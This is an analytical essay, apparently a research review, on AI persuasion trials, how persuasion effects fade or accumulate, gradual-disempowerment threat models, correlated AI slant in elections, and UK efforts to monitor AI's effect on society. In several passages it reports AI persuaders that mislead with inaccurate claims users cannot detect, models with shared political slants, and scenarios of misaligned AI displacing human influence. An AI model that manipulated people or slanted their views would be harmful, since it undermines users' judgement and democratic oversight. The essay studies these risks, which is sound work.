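In the lasting-residue model, 14% of each effect is permanent and the rest fades, which roughly matches the ten-month follow-up. Each conversation therefore has a lasting effect of 1.4 points, and ten conversations add up to 14 points.

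| Monthly conversations so far | Constant fading: just after the latest | Constant fading: a month later | Lasting residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 33.6 |

In the first few months, the constant-fading model predicts larger effects than the lasting-residue model. After two years, the lasting residue is five times as large as the effect that constant fading leaves between conversations, and it is still growing. A persuader would have to keep talking to people to maintain the effect under constant fading, but could stop and keep the gains under the lasting-residue model.

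The ten-month follow-up is hard to reconcile with an effect that keeps a constant 40% of its size each month. At that rate, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 after ten months. Even if every participant had returned after only five months, 0.13 points would remain, which is below the interval the researchers found. A slower constant rate of fading doesn't fit either, because keeping 14% after ten months would require keeping about 82% each month, and the one-month follow-up found about half that.

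An effect that fades quickly at first, then slowly or not at all, would fit both results. If 14% of the effect lasts and the rest shrinks by 70% each month, 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten. Ten monthly conversations, each with an initial effect of 10 points, would then add up to 26 points just after the last one, 14 of them permanent.

However, the 40% and the 14% come from different studies, and nobody has measured the same people at both times. The one-month figures are for GPT-4o using a range of persuasion strategies, while the later ones are for six models that all used the information prompt, and the policies also differed. Effects might have lasted longer in one study than in the other. An effect that is still there after ten months may also be gone after twenty, and no follow-up has been long enough to test the assumption that effects are lasting.

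### Ceilings, resistance and rival messages

Both models also assume that the tenth conversation moves a person as far as the first. This can't be true in general. If each effect decays at a constant rate and 40% of it remains after a month, weekly conversations of 10 points each would add up to about 52 points, and daily ones to more than 300, on a 100-point scale.

Repeated effects can add up only as far as the scale allows. On a 100-point scale, someone who has moved from 60 to 90 can move only another 10. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention influential communication theories that propose hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. A second conversation about the same policy may also offer few new facts, which would limit its effect if new information is what persuades people.

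Some evidence suggests that AI persuasion works differently on people who already agree. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, participants talked with an AI that tried either to weaken or to strengthen their stated political views. The weakening conversations reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, while the strengthening conversations showed no effect. If this holds more widely, a campaign's first conversation with an opponent might weaken their opinion, but later ones might do little to strengthen the new one. However, the experiment measured confidence, and a person can come to agree more with a policy without feeling more certain. It also tested views that participants already held, not views that a chatbot had just persuaded them to adopt.

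Repetition could make people more resistant, if they came to recognise what the chatbot was doing, or less resistant, because claims often seem more believable once they are familiar. None of the follow-ups can show which happens, because they did not vary how often people heard the same case.

Opposing messages would change the totals even if every message were equally persuasive. Suppose an opposing chatbot has every second conversation and shifts the person's opinion 10 points the other way. Under constant fading, with 40% of the shift remaining by the next conversation, the opinion would swing between 7.1 points above its starting level and 7.1 points below, instead of climbing to 16.7 points above. Under the lasting-residue model, the lasting effects of each pair of conversations would cancel out.

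In practice, a correction may not fully undo the effect of AI persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory. An AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in it, and later corrections reversed the increase. That is encouraging for cases where a correction follows a single attempt at persuasion. But someone who has heard the same theory from a chatbot for a year may be harder to convince otherwise, and many misled people never get a correction.

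### Trials that repeated the exposure

Two of the longer trials exposed people to AI many times. In the eight-week experiment by Kalla and colleagues, hidden arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one open conversation. This is evidence that occasional, hidden arguments on one policy don't add up quickly.

The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, though. That conversation came after the participants' time with an ordinary chatbot, so its effect had probably had little time to fade, while some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old. But even if only 14% of the open conversation's effect lasted ten months, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain, which is at least as much as eight weeks of covert argument had achieved.

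How often the policy came up depended on the user, so the result doesn't support one model of accumulation over the other. The effects may not have added up, or people may have met the argument too rarely.

Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots is more informative about repetition, because it measured the same outcomes again and again. Some effects shrank. The greater appeal of the warm chatbots faded over 20 sessions, and people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all the chatbots, slightly faster with the warmer ones. Other effects grew, as the comparison between emotional and political conversations shows:

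| Lead of emotional over political conversations, in points | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance score | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 4.2 | 9.3 |

The growing differences between the groups are good evidence that some effects of talking to an AI about personal matters build up over a month, since the researchers randomly assigned the subject of conversation. This happened even though people's ratings of how helpful the emotional conversations were fell over time relative to the political ones. With only a single session, the researchers would have overestimated how much people keep liking a warm chatbot and underestimated how much more they come to tell it.

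This is the closest the institute's trials come to measuring accumulation, but the growth seen over four weeks may level off afterwards. Everyone in the trial also had the same schedule, so it cannot show how the number of sessions matters. The results do not carry over to political opinions, because a user can become more open with a chatbot without becoming easier to persuade.

### Randomising the number of conversations

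To find out whether small effects add up, researchers would have to randomly assign how many persuasive conversations people have and how far apart, then follow everyone for a year or more. No trial published in 2026 appears to have done this. The nearest is *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversation turns from people who talked with persuasive AI on several occasions, with persuasion measured after each session. It can help researchers study how trust and persuasion develop in different kinds of people. But unless a comparison group had fewer persuasive sessions over the same period, a rise from one session to the next could come from practice or outside events. In the November 2026 revision of their paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues still leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work.

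In such a trial, participants could talk with an AI once a month for a year. One group would have 12 persuasive conversations about the same policy, another would have four, another one, and a control group none. Neutral chats would make up the difference, so that the groups spend similar amounts of time with AI and hear from the researchers about equally often. A further group could have all 12 persuasive conversations within a month, to test whether spacing matters.

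The most important measurement would come well after the last persuasive conversation. If each conversation moves people 10 points and the effect fades at a constant 40%, less than 0.1 points would remain six months after the twelfth conversation. If 14% of each effect lasts instead, 16.8 points would remain. The trial would not need a huge sample to distinguish these outcomes. With ratings that have a standard deviation of 25 points, 500 people per group at the final survey would give a margin of error of about 3 points.

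Detecting the lasting effect of a single conversation would be much harder. Researchers would need about 5,000 people per group at the end of the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining effect of 1.4 points, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for initial opinions. If 31% dropped out, as in the follow-up with expert persuaders, they would have to start with more than 7,000 per group. It would therefore be easier to test whether the effects of 12 conversations add up than to measure precisely how the effect of one fades.

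The design could also test rival messages by having one group alternate between chatbots on opposite sides. It could also test whether use grows. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, it checked how much each group still used the app or games it had been assigned. A year-long trial could do the same for advice or political questions by leaving the chatbot available after the assigned conversations and recording who returns to it.

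Keeping people in the trial would be the main difficulty. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants through four weeks of daily conversations, but the year-long survey of Character.AI users lost nearly two thirds of its sample. People who dislike being argued with would be more likely to leave a group with 12 persuasive conversations than a group with one. If the researchers analysed only those who stayed, the effects might seem to add up just because the most resistant people had left. The researchers would need to keep collecting ratings from everyone, including people who had stopped talking to the chatbot, and compare the groups as originally assigned.

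## From changed individuals to human influence over institutions

Even a year-long trial that found lasting effects would show only that people had changed. Human influence also requires institutions to respond to what people want and decide, so measuring it requires studying institutions too. Suppose public support for the bus subsidy rises from 50 to 60. People have influence over that part of the budget if the government spends more on buses as a result, but not if it would have spent the same at any level of support, however generous the subsidy is.

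People must also be able to change course later. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set goals and reset them. The number of people who have a say matters too, because a government could depend on what people want while obeying only a hundred shareholders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but this rating does not show how that agency is distributed among people. Finally, people's wants have to be their own. If a company can decide what voters want, a parliament that obeys the voters is in effect obeying the company.

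Persuasion trials mainly provide evidence about whether people's wants are their own, while the fear of gradual disempowerment is mostly that institutions will stop responding to those wants.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people steer institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but that institutions have also served people because they needed them. A company can't produce anything if its workers leave, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Cultures have had a similar limit, since ideas that stopped people from working or feeding themselves tended to die out. If AI can do the work, institutions can function without people's cooperation and have less reason to earn it.

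Each step can be small and sensible. For example, a firm automates its accounting to save money, and its rivals follow. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, so the government raises more of its revenue from AI companies. Those companies can then spend more on lobbying, while AI writes more of what people read about the subject. When people lose influence in one area, they lose it more easily in the next, even though nobody planned this and no AI system seized power. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the result could be effectively irreversible.

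Some governments already depend mainly on income that does not come from their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by taxes on AI with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have less incentive to look after their people. The paper adds that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia instead shows that citizens can receive generous public services without being able to elect a national parliament. Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and its government still answers to voters, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal.

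*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the argument to individual users. If people working with AI produce results that reflect human values less well, but outcompete people working without it, more of a society's important work will drift away from those values. This outcome depends on competition between organisations as well as on AI's effect on users, so a trial of users could establish only part of the argument.

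### Who would still have power?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people didn't intend) or end with a few people holding most of the power. People could lose their wages and still own companies and machines, and governments could tax what AI earned. The dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

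This narrows the claim more than it refutes it. If a few owners and officials keep control, most people have still lost their influence. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. People who lose their savings can normally go back to work, but not if nobody needs their labour. Nor does a formal title guarantee control: Britain collects taxes in the king's name, and he has almost no say in how the government spends them. (Kings lost that power partly through war and execution, though, so the example does not show that power slips away quietly.)

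*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal identity for AI agents, responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote gives people influence only if the result changes what the government does.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people notice what is happening and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies. Jedlička therefore expects AI's development to branch, reverse or change suddenly. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. But resistance has often worked because people could withhold something, and workers have no leverage in a strike if nobody needs their labour. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on, when people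 still have little to resist.

Davidson also expects a slow process to leave time to respond, with help from powerful AI. Kulveit, in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, treats handing the problem to future AI as one way people avoid the argument. Whether that help would be useful depends on how well AI will serve people's interests when companies and states compete. They disagree about this, and neither offers measurements that could settle it.

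### From a trial to a loss of influence

Someone who cites a persuasion trial as evidence that people are losing influence needs all of these premises:

1. Conversations with AI change what people believe, want or do.
2. In ordinary life, this happens to enough people, and lasts long enough, to change a population.
3. The changes push in the same direction instead of cancelling out.
4. The new views owe more to the AI, or to whoever controls it, than to people's own reasons and interests.
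5. Institutions act on the new views.
6. People cannot notice this and reverse it.

The trials provide good evidence that conversations with chatbots change people. There is much less evidence of large-scale change, since few people ask chatbots about elections and most of the effect of one conversation disappears within months. The changes could push people in the same direction or in different ones, depending on who instructs the models. They could also override people's own reasons, depending on the models' replies. No trial described here observed an institution. The experiment that showed people a chatbot's instructions found that they can resist its influence once they know what it was instructed to do, but it did not test whether the public would discover a hidden slant without being told.

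The premise that institutions act on the new views is also hard to reconcile with gradual disempowerment. If a government no longer needed its citizens' agreement, nobody would gain much by using chatbots to get it, so heavy spending on AI persuasion would be a sign that public opinion still mattered. Persuasion threatens people's influence by changing what they want, but evidence of that danger is not evidence that what they want will become irrelevant because institutions no longer need them.

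### People who change their minds because they learn something

A woman in a trial opposes a bus subsidy until a chatbot tells her, correctly, that it would pay for a route past her mother's house. Her rating of the subsidy then rises by 30 points. She has lost no influence over the government and may have gained some, because what she now asks of it fits her interests better. The trial would have recorded the same rise if the chatbot had invented the route.

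Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. A change in opinion does not show which took place. In the trials comparing AI with expert persuaders, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. We can't say whether these people had more or less control over their own opinions without knowing what convinced them.

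Asking participants whether they were misled would not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. People can reject a bad reason only if they can recognise it, and little in a chat window helps them do so. Researchers can check the claims themselves and test what people know afterwards, as the institute did when it compared chatbots with internet search.

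### Officials who stop checking

Now suppose that AI persuades nobody about buses, and public support stays at 50. A transport official receives 100 AI recommendations a month about which routes to fund, and would disagree with 10 if they read the files. At first the official reads every file and corrects all 10. A year later the official reads one in five, chosen at random, and corrects two on average, so the other eight go through even though nobody's opinion has changed.

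A persuasion trial among the public would correctly find no effect. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a system that can only talk comes to act through its user as the user stops second-guessing it. A pre-release check that no single answer can do much harm would miss this, because the danger comes from a habit that forms during use. In the institute's advice trial, most people reported following an AI's suggestions, but these were about their own lives and came from a single conversation.

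Delegation is not always a loss. Ministers have always left most decisions to civil servants, and Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned and more competent AI could be a grave mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also does not treat dependence in itself as disempowerment. People keep their influence if they can still change the goals and the rules and get different decisions as a result. For example, if parliament tells the ministry to favour villages over cities and the recommendations change accordingly, voters still have influence through parliament, even if the official reads nothing. They lose that influence, in a way no opinion survey would show, if the ministry can no longer work out how to change the system or has dismissed everyone who could do the job without it.

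### Rival campaigns with one supplier

Suppose two parties use chatbots to reach the same voters. One moves them 10 points to the left and the other 10 points to the right. Average opinion stays where it was, but both parties rent the same model from the same company.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. It could favour whoever can afford the best systems, which probably means governments, large companies and rich campaigns. But even if rivals have equal access, power could pass to the companies that build the systems, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

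The supplier could favor one party while serving both. If its model argued 10% less effectively for the right, the left's chatbot would shift people by 10 points and the right's by 9, so the left would gain a point among everyone who heard both. The party on the right could test its chatbot on 500 people, with 500 more in a control group, and find that it worked very well, but the margin of error would be about 3 points, too wide to tell 9 from 10. Such a bias could also be unintentional. In the benchmark that ranked Claude first, all four models moved more people when they argued for the liberal side, although that may be due to the mix of participants.

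Campaigns may also come to need fewer people. A candidate who relies on volunteers has to keep their support, because they can leave if the candidate changes position on something they care about. A candidate who relies on chatbots doesn't face this constraint. The finding that AI out-persuades experts in text therefore matters even if every campaign uses AI and no voter's opinion changes on balance, because AI that persuades this well makes human persuaders easier to replace.

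Hackenburg and colleagues also give reasons for expecting the opposite. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals, and conversations full of facts could leave citizens better informed. Whether citizens gain depends on what AI replaces, since much political campaigning is already selective or misleading. Some models in the trials were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. People may also be unable to absorb so many claims.

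Small groups would still have to pay to reach people, which appears to be most of the cost, based on the earlier estimates. AI would most help groups that already have an audience, such as a charity with thousands of supporters on its mailing list and nobody free to answer their questions. These groups would still depend on the company supplying the AI.

### A slant too small to notice

If almost everyone uses the same assistant, even a slight slant on the subject of a referendum can matter. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why. If each voter is slightly more likely than not to choose the better of two options, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right, because most of the mistakes cancel out.

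Suppose voters have a 51% chance of choosing the transport plan that would serve them better, and an AI assistant lowers this to 49%. The assistant changes the vote of about one person in 50.

| Number of voters | Chance that the better plan wins, without the slant | With the slant |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,000,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

In a larger electorate, random mistakes by individual voters are more likely to cancel out, but a slant that voters share is more likely to decide the result. A trial could easily miss such a slant. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error for the difference between groups would be about 4.4 percentage points, and researchers would need about 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

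The example depends on a close vote. If 60% of voters would have chosen the better plan, a slant of 2 points would not change the outcome. The example also depends on nearly universal exposure. Only 8% of American adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. If the same share of voters used the assistant for the referendum, it would have to move them by 25 points on average to shift the overall vote by 2 points. The eight-week experiment is a poor guide to the effect of such a slant, because its chatbot pushed users on opposite sides in opposite directions.

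Sharing a source also matters when nobody knows which way it leans. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how groups solve problems, gives a formula for the number of independent voters that *n* correlated voters are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *γ*)

Here *γ* is the correlation between any two voters' errors. At 0.1, a thousand voters are only as reliable as about ten independent ones. At 0.0001, a million voters are equivalent to about 9,900. If each has a 51% chance of being right, that correlation raises the chance of a wrong result from practically zero to about 2%. A common influence that typically raises or lowers everyone's chance of being right by half a percentage point is enough to create it. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains the extreme case, in which voters who all follow one source reproduce its decision, however many of them there are.

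Asking a second AI helps only if it makes different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three will be wrong in 0.8% of cases. If they always err together, this rises to 20%, and the user can't tell from their agreement whether they are right or wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that real AI advisers are rarely independent, but it also cites measurements in which pairs of leading models disagreed on 16–38% of multiple-choice questions.

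Some evidence suggests that models share slants on political subjects. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models from five families to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics without changing their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism, and the shifts were largely similar across families. However, a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business found that users perceived OpenAI's models as leaning left four times as strongly as Google's. That study measured perceived slant, and a slant that people notice may influence them less.

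People's own politics may not protect them from a chatbot's political bias. In a University of Washington experiment, both Democrats and Republicans who used a biased chatbot were more likely to lean towards its bias than people who used the ordinary version.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also model what happens when people read each other's edited posts. In their model, AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everybody and never changes their mind. Suppose average opinion is 50 on a 100-point scale, and AI moves each post 5% of the way towards 70, so that a post expressing 50 comes out as 51. If people give a weight of 20% to their original opinion and 80% to what they read, average opinion (*x*) settles where:

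*x* = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (0.95 × *x* + 0.05 × 70)

The solution is 53.3, so a one-point edit moves the population by more than three points. If people instead give 80% of the weight to their original opinion, the shift is only about a quarter of a point. The model assumes that AI edits everything people read from each other, which is far from true today. But a platform can introduce a slant for all its users at once. When Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, they found an anti-abortion bias and traced it to a single guideline in X's instructions.

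### What a control group cannot show

The treatment and control groups in a trial live in the same country. If AI leads a ministry to stop consulting the public, people in both groups lose the same influence over its decisions. The difference between the groups is therefore zero, however large the loss is and however many people take part.

| Part of human influence | What a trial of individuals can measure |
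|---|---|
| Beliefs | changes in opinion and knowledge, and the accuracy of what people heard |
| Choices | actions such as signing, donating or accepting bad advice |
| Attachment | whether people want an AI's company and mind losing it |
| Who decides | nothing about where an organisation has given AI the final say |
| Who is needed | whether AI can do a task as well as a person, but not whether employers replace people |
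| Whether institutions respond | nothing, if both groups live under the same institutions |

Jedlička lists attachment and reactance (resisting because one feels pushed) among the social mechanisms that could redirect AI's development. People fond of their chatbots might oppose limits on AI companies, while people who feel manipulated might demand them. A trial could measure either attitude in its participants, but not whether a government would act on it.

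## What would make such trials a measure of society

Governments can track unemployment because statisticians regularly ask a sample of the whole population the same questions. A measure of AI's influence on society would need the same regularity, and a way to separate that influence from everything else that changes over the years.

The sample has to come from the whole population, because people who sign up for paid surveys may use AI more than others and respond to it differently. Matching them to the census on a few characteristics does not solve this. Enock and Margetts matched their British sample on age, gender and region, but 59% of the participants had a university degree and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

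Participants also have to use AI as they ordinarily would, because a conversation they are told to have may affect them differently from one they choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a month-long trial of daily chats.

Later surveys have to repeat the same questions. Enock and Margetts cite one British survey from 2025 in which 40% of people had used a language model, and another from 2026 in which 58% had. Use has probably grown, but different organisations ran the two surveys, so part of the 18-point difference may come from their samples or wording.

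A baseline, a measurement taken before the change being studied, is easy to forget. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up 114 of the 149 people who had completed a five-week study a year earlier. The researchers asked about problematic use only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had increased.

The outcome a trial measures has to match the claim it is used to support. Opinion ratings may be enough for a claim about public opinion, but a claim about elections requires data on votes, and a claim about human influence requires evidence of what institutions do.

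Finally, the trials would need to separate AI's effect from other causes. In the one-year follow-up, the share of participants who reported a mental-health condition rose from 47% to 68%. AI might have contributed, but so might a hard year or a greater willingness to report a condition. Only a comparison with similar people who used AI differently could distinguish these causes.

The table applies these criteria to the main studies, with repetition and baseline in one column. The last two rows are monitoring projects. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) tracked what British listed companies write about AI in their annual reports. *How are AI Agents used?* (AI Security Institute, March 2026) counted downloads of the tools that let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) work with other software.

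| Study | Sample | Ordinary use of AI | Repeated from a baseline | Outcome | Separates AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion on policy, 2024–25 | paid volunteers | no | no | opinion ratings | yes |
| AI against expert persuaders | paid volunteers | no | no | opinion ratings, donations | yes |
| Real petitions | paid volunteers | no | no | signatures, donations | yes |
| Personal advice | volunteers resembling the census | no | no | reported actions, wellbeing | partly |
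| Warm and cold chatbots | volunteers resembling the census | no | no | attachment, wellbeing | only between kinds of chatbot |
| Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot | volunteers | partly | no | opinion ratings | yes |
| Two weeks without AI | paid volunteers who used ChatGPT daily | yes | no | loneliness, time with others | yes |
| Enock and Margetts | volunteers matched on age, gender and region | yes | first survey only | use, trust, attitudes | no |
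| Jaworski and Sutton | nearly all UK-incorporated listed companies | if disclosed | yes, from 2020 | statements in annual reports | no |
| Agent tools | publicly released tools | yes | yes, from November 2024 | downloads | no |

Most of the trials also asked participants the same questions before and after. That gives a baseline for each participant but not for the country, so the trials have a "no" in the fourth column. They provide strong evidence about cause but are weak on nearly everything else. The two monitoring projects follow real changes, over 16 months for agent tools and six years for annual reports, but cannot show what caused them. None of the ten measured whether an institution's decisions depend on what people want.

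### Tests of models or studies of people?

The best argument for calling the institute's trials model tests is that the researchers varied the AI. In the largest persuasion study, they randomised the model, its training and its instructions, then compared the results by model size and prompt. The participants were there to show what each model could do. The conversations happened only because the researchers arranged them, so the study doesn't measure how common such conversations are. New models also make the results out of date much faster than changes in the British public do.

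The AI Security Institute's own descriptions support this reading. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists "human-impact studies" among its methods for assessing AI capabilities, alongside automated tests and attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as two years of testing that shows what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. Gausen treats the analysis of chat logs after a model's release as a separate method from randomised trials, and says the logs allow researchers to track behaviour in the real world.

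But many of the things these trials measured are facts about people that a test of the model alone would not need, such as how much of an opinion change is left after ten months, whether someone acts on advice about their job, and whether they stay to say goodbye to a chatbot. Gausen recommends such trials because influence depends on people as well as on models. Some trials also randomised things other than the model, such as whether people talked about their feelings or about politics. The institute has also run surveys alongside its trials to estimate how many people seek company or political information from AI. Together with the responses measured in the trials, these estimates seem to describe a society.

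The second argument shows that the trials are more than model tests, but not that they measure society. The response and the prevalence come from different people, so multiplying them can give a very inaccurate estimate. Suppose that 10% of adults discuss politics with chatbots, and that a persuasive conversation moves them by 4 points because they have heard most of the arguments, but would move everyone else by 10. A trial on a perfectly representative sample of the country would find an average effect of 9.4 points, and multiplying that by 10% gives a shift in public opinion of 0.94 points. The true shift is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4 points, because the people who are easiest to persuade don't have these conversations.

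The *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's early research suggests growing persuasive capabilities "have not yet manifested in increased real-world belief in misinformation". This evidence cannot support that claim, because researchers would have to measure the public's belief in the same false statements over several years. The institute had a single survey and trials in which chatbots left people about as well informed as internet search did. These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots were misinforming voters more than search engines were, but they are little evidence of whether belief in misinformation was rising.

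### What the institute planned to monitor

The institute has wanted to do more than run trials since at least 2025. In *Navigating the uncharted*, from July of that year, the AI Security Institute set its Societal Resilience team four tasks:

- mapping where people really use advanced AI, including uses that nobody has approved
- measuring which groups and systems are most vulnerable, and how harm to individuals could grow into a wider crisis
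- building monitoring systems, with risk indicators that follow these dangers as adoption spreads
- testing remedies, from technical safeguards to government policies

The institute's research agenda adds that the team would combine statistics with interviews, case studies and field observation.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the first large publication to address some of this. Its section on society covers political information and persuasion, emotional dependence, and critical infrastructure. The institute limited the section to impacts "closely coupled with capability progress" and left out more diffuse economic effects. That limit is sensible for an organisation whose expertise is in models, but it excludes much of what worries people about gradual disempowerment, such as a slow fall in demand for workers.

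When the companion app Character.AI stopped working on 10 June 2025, posts in its Reddit community rose to more than 30 times their usual rate of about 33 an hour, or roughly 1,000 an hour. Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, lost sleep or other symptoms that they compared to withdrawal. An outage is close to a natural experiment, since users lose access at a time they did not choose. But the community has some 2.5 million members, so even if a different person wrote each post, only about 0.04% of members posted in an hour, and some of them may only have been asking whether the app was down for everyone.

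The team's work on agent tools is the closest the institute has published to a continuing indicator. It began in the *Trends Report* with about 1,000 finance tools. A joint project with the Bank of England expanded it to 177,436 tools of all kinds and added an online dashboard. Over 16 months, tools for taking action, such as running code or operating a computer, rose from 24% to 65% of downloads. The number of tool servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. These figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which proposes that regulators use the method to monitor what agents are equipped to do, in addition to what models write.

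These figures show that developers are giving agents more power to act, but not which decisions anyone has handed over. A company might download a payment tool, try it once and delete it, while a bank that builds its own tools would not appear in the data. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the data mostly reflect programmers so far.

Jaworski and Sutton's observatory, which the Societal Resilience team funded and advised, comes closer to measuring institutions. They used a language model to classify every passage about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, and the share that described the company's own use of AI rose from 13.8% to 45.2%. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports disclosed AI risks in what the researchers considered substantive terms, naming a specific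 mechanism and concrete measures against it.

The researchers stress that a company's disclosures about AI do not measure its exposure to AI. A company may mention AI because investors expect it to, or keep quiet about a system it depends on. Four-fifths of the 2025 reports from energy companies did not mention AI as a risk, which could mean that these companies use little AI or that they have not thought about its risks. The model's classifications are also rough. When checked against human labels, 82% of its risk tags were correct, but only 57% of its adoption tags were. After reading every passage tagged as describing actual harm, Jaworski and Sutton found incidents caused by AI in just four reports. They attribute the low number to companies reporting incidents elsewhere, rather than to incidents being rare.

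The observatory could still help with one of the team's main concerns, that many companies may depend on the same AI system and fail together. Microsoft appeared as an AI supplier in 98 of the 2025 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. These counts suggest concentration but don't measure it, since only 19% of reports mentioned any outside supplier. A regulator that could require companies to name their suppliers would learn far more.

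Progress on the other tasks is harder to see. In *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute announced joint research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations, without promising access to Microsoft's usage data. Of the institute's two Human Influence posts of 2026, one covers a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, and the other covers how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy. Both concern model behaviour, and a remedy that works on a model still needs testing on people. In December 2025 the institute said it aimed to publish regular editions of the *Trends Report*, but its list of updates had no second edition by late October 2026.

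A series that has to run for decades also needs an owner that will last. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of AI governance, notes that the institute has no basis in legislation and that politicians changed its scope within 15 months of its founding. A minister has already renamed the institute, and a later one could end its monitoring just as easily.

### What medicine does after approval

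Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial before approval can show that a drug works, but it usually includes too few people, for too short a time, to find rare or slow harms. If none of *n* participants suffers a particular harm, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true rate is about:

3 / *n*

If a trial with 2,000 participants finds no cases of a harm, that harm could still affect one person in 670, or 75,000 people in a country with 50 million adults.

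So regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. In Britain, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme, which the government set up in 1964 after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Reports are good at revealing harms that are otherwise very rare, as those defects were, but much worse at revealing an increase in something common. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for about five years before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, when a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one in a patient taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug.

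AI could cause both kinds of harm. If a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself, a report with the transcript may be enough to identify the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that Britain has no effective system for reporting AI incidents, and creating one would help with such cases. But loneliness, weaker friendships and changes in political opinion are more like heart attacks. They are common without AI, and no number of individual reports would show how much AI adds to them.

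Monitoring AI is also harder than monitoring drugs, because a company can change a chatbot overnight without renaming it, whereas a drug keeps the same formula for years. And health services keep records of who received which drug, while the only comparable records of AI use belong to the companies that sell it.

### Panels and usage records

A panel study that interviews the same random sample of the public every year would meet most of the criteria. It could show whether people become lonelier before or after they start using a chatbot heavily, which a single survey cannot. Its weakness is that people choose how much to use AI. Someone whose marriage ends may turn to a chatbot and become lonelier in the same month, and yearly questions about chatbot use and loneliness would not reveal that the divorce caused both. Panels also lose members. In the one-year follow-up on problematic use, 35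 of the 149 participants did not return.

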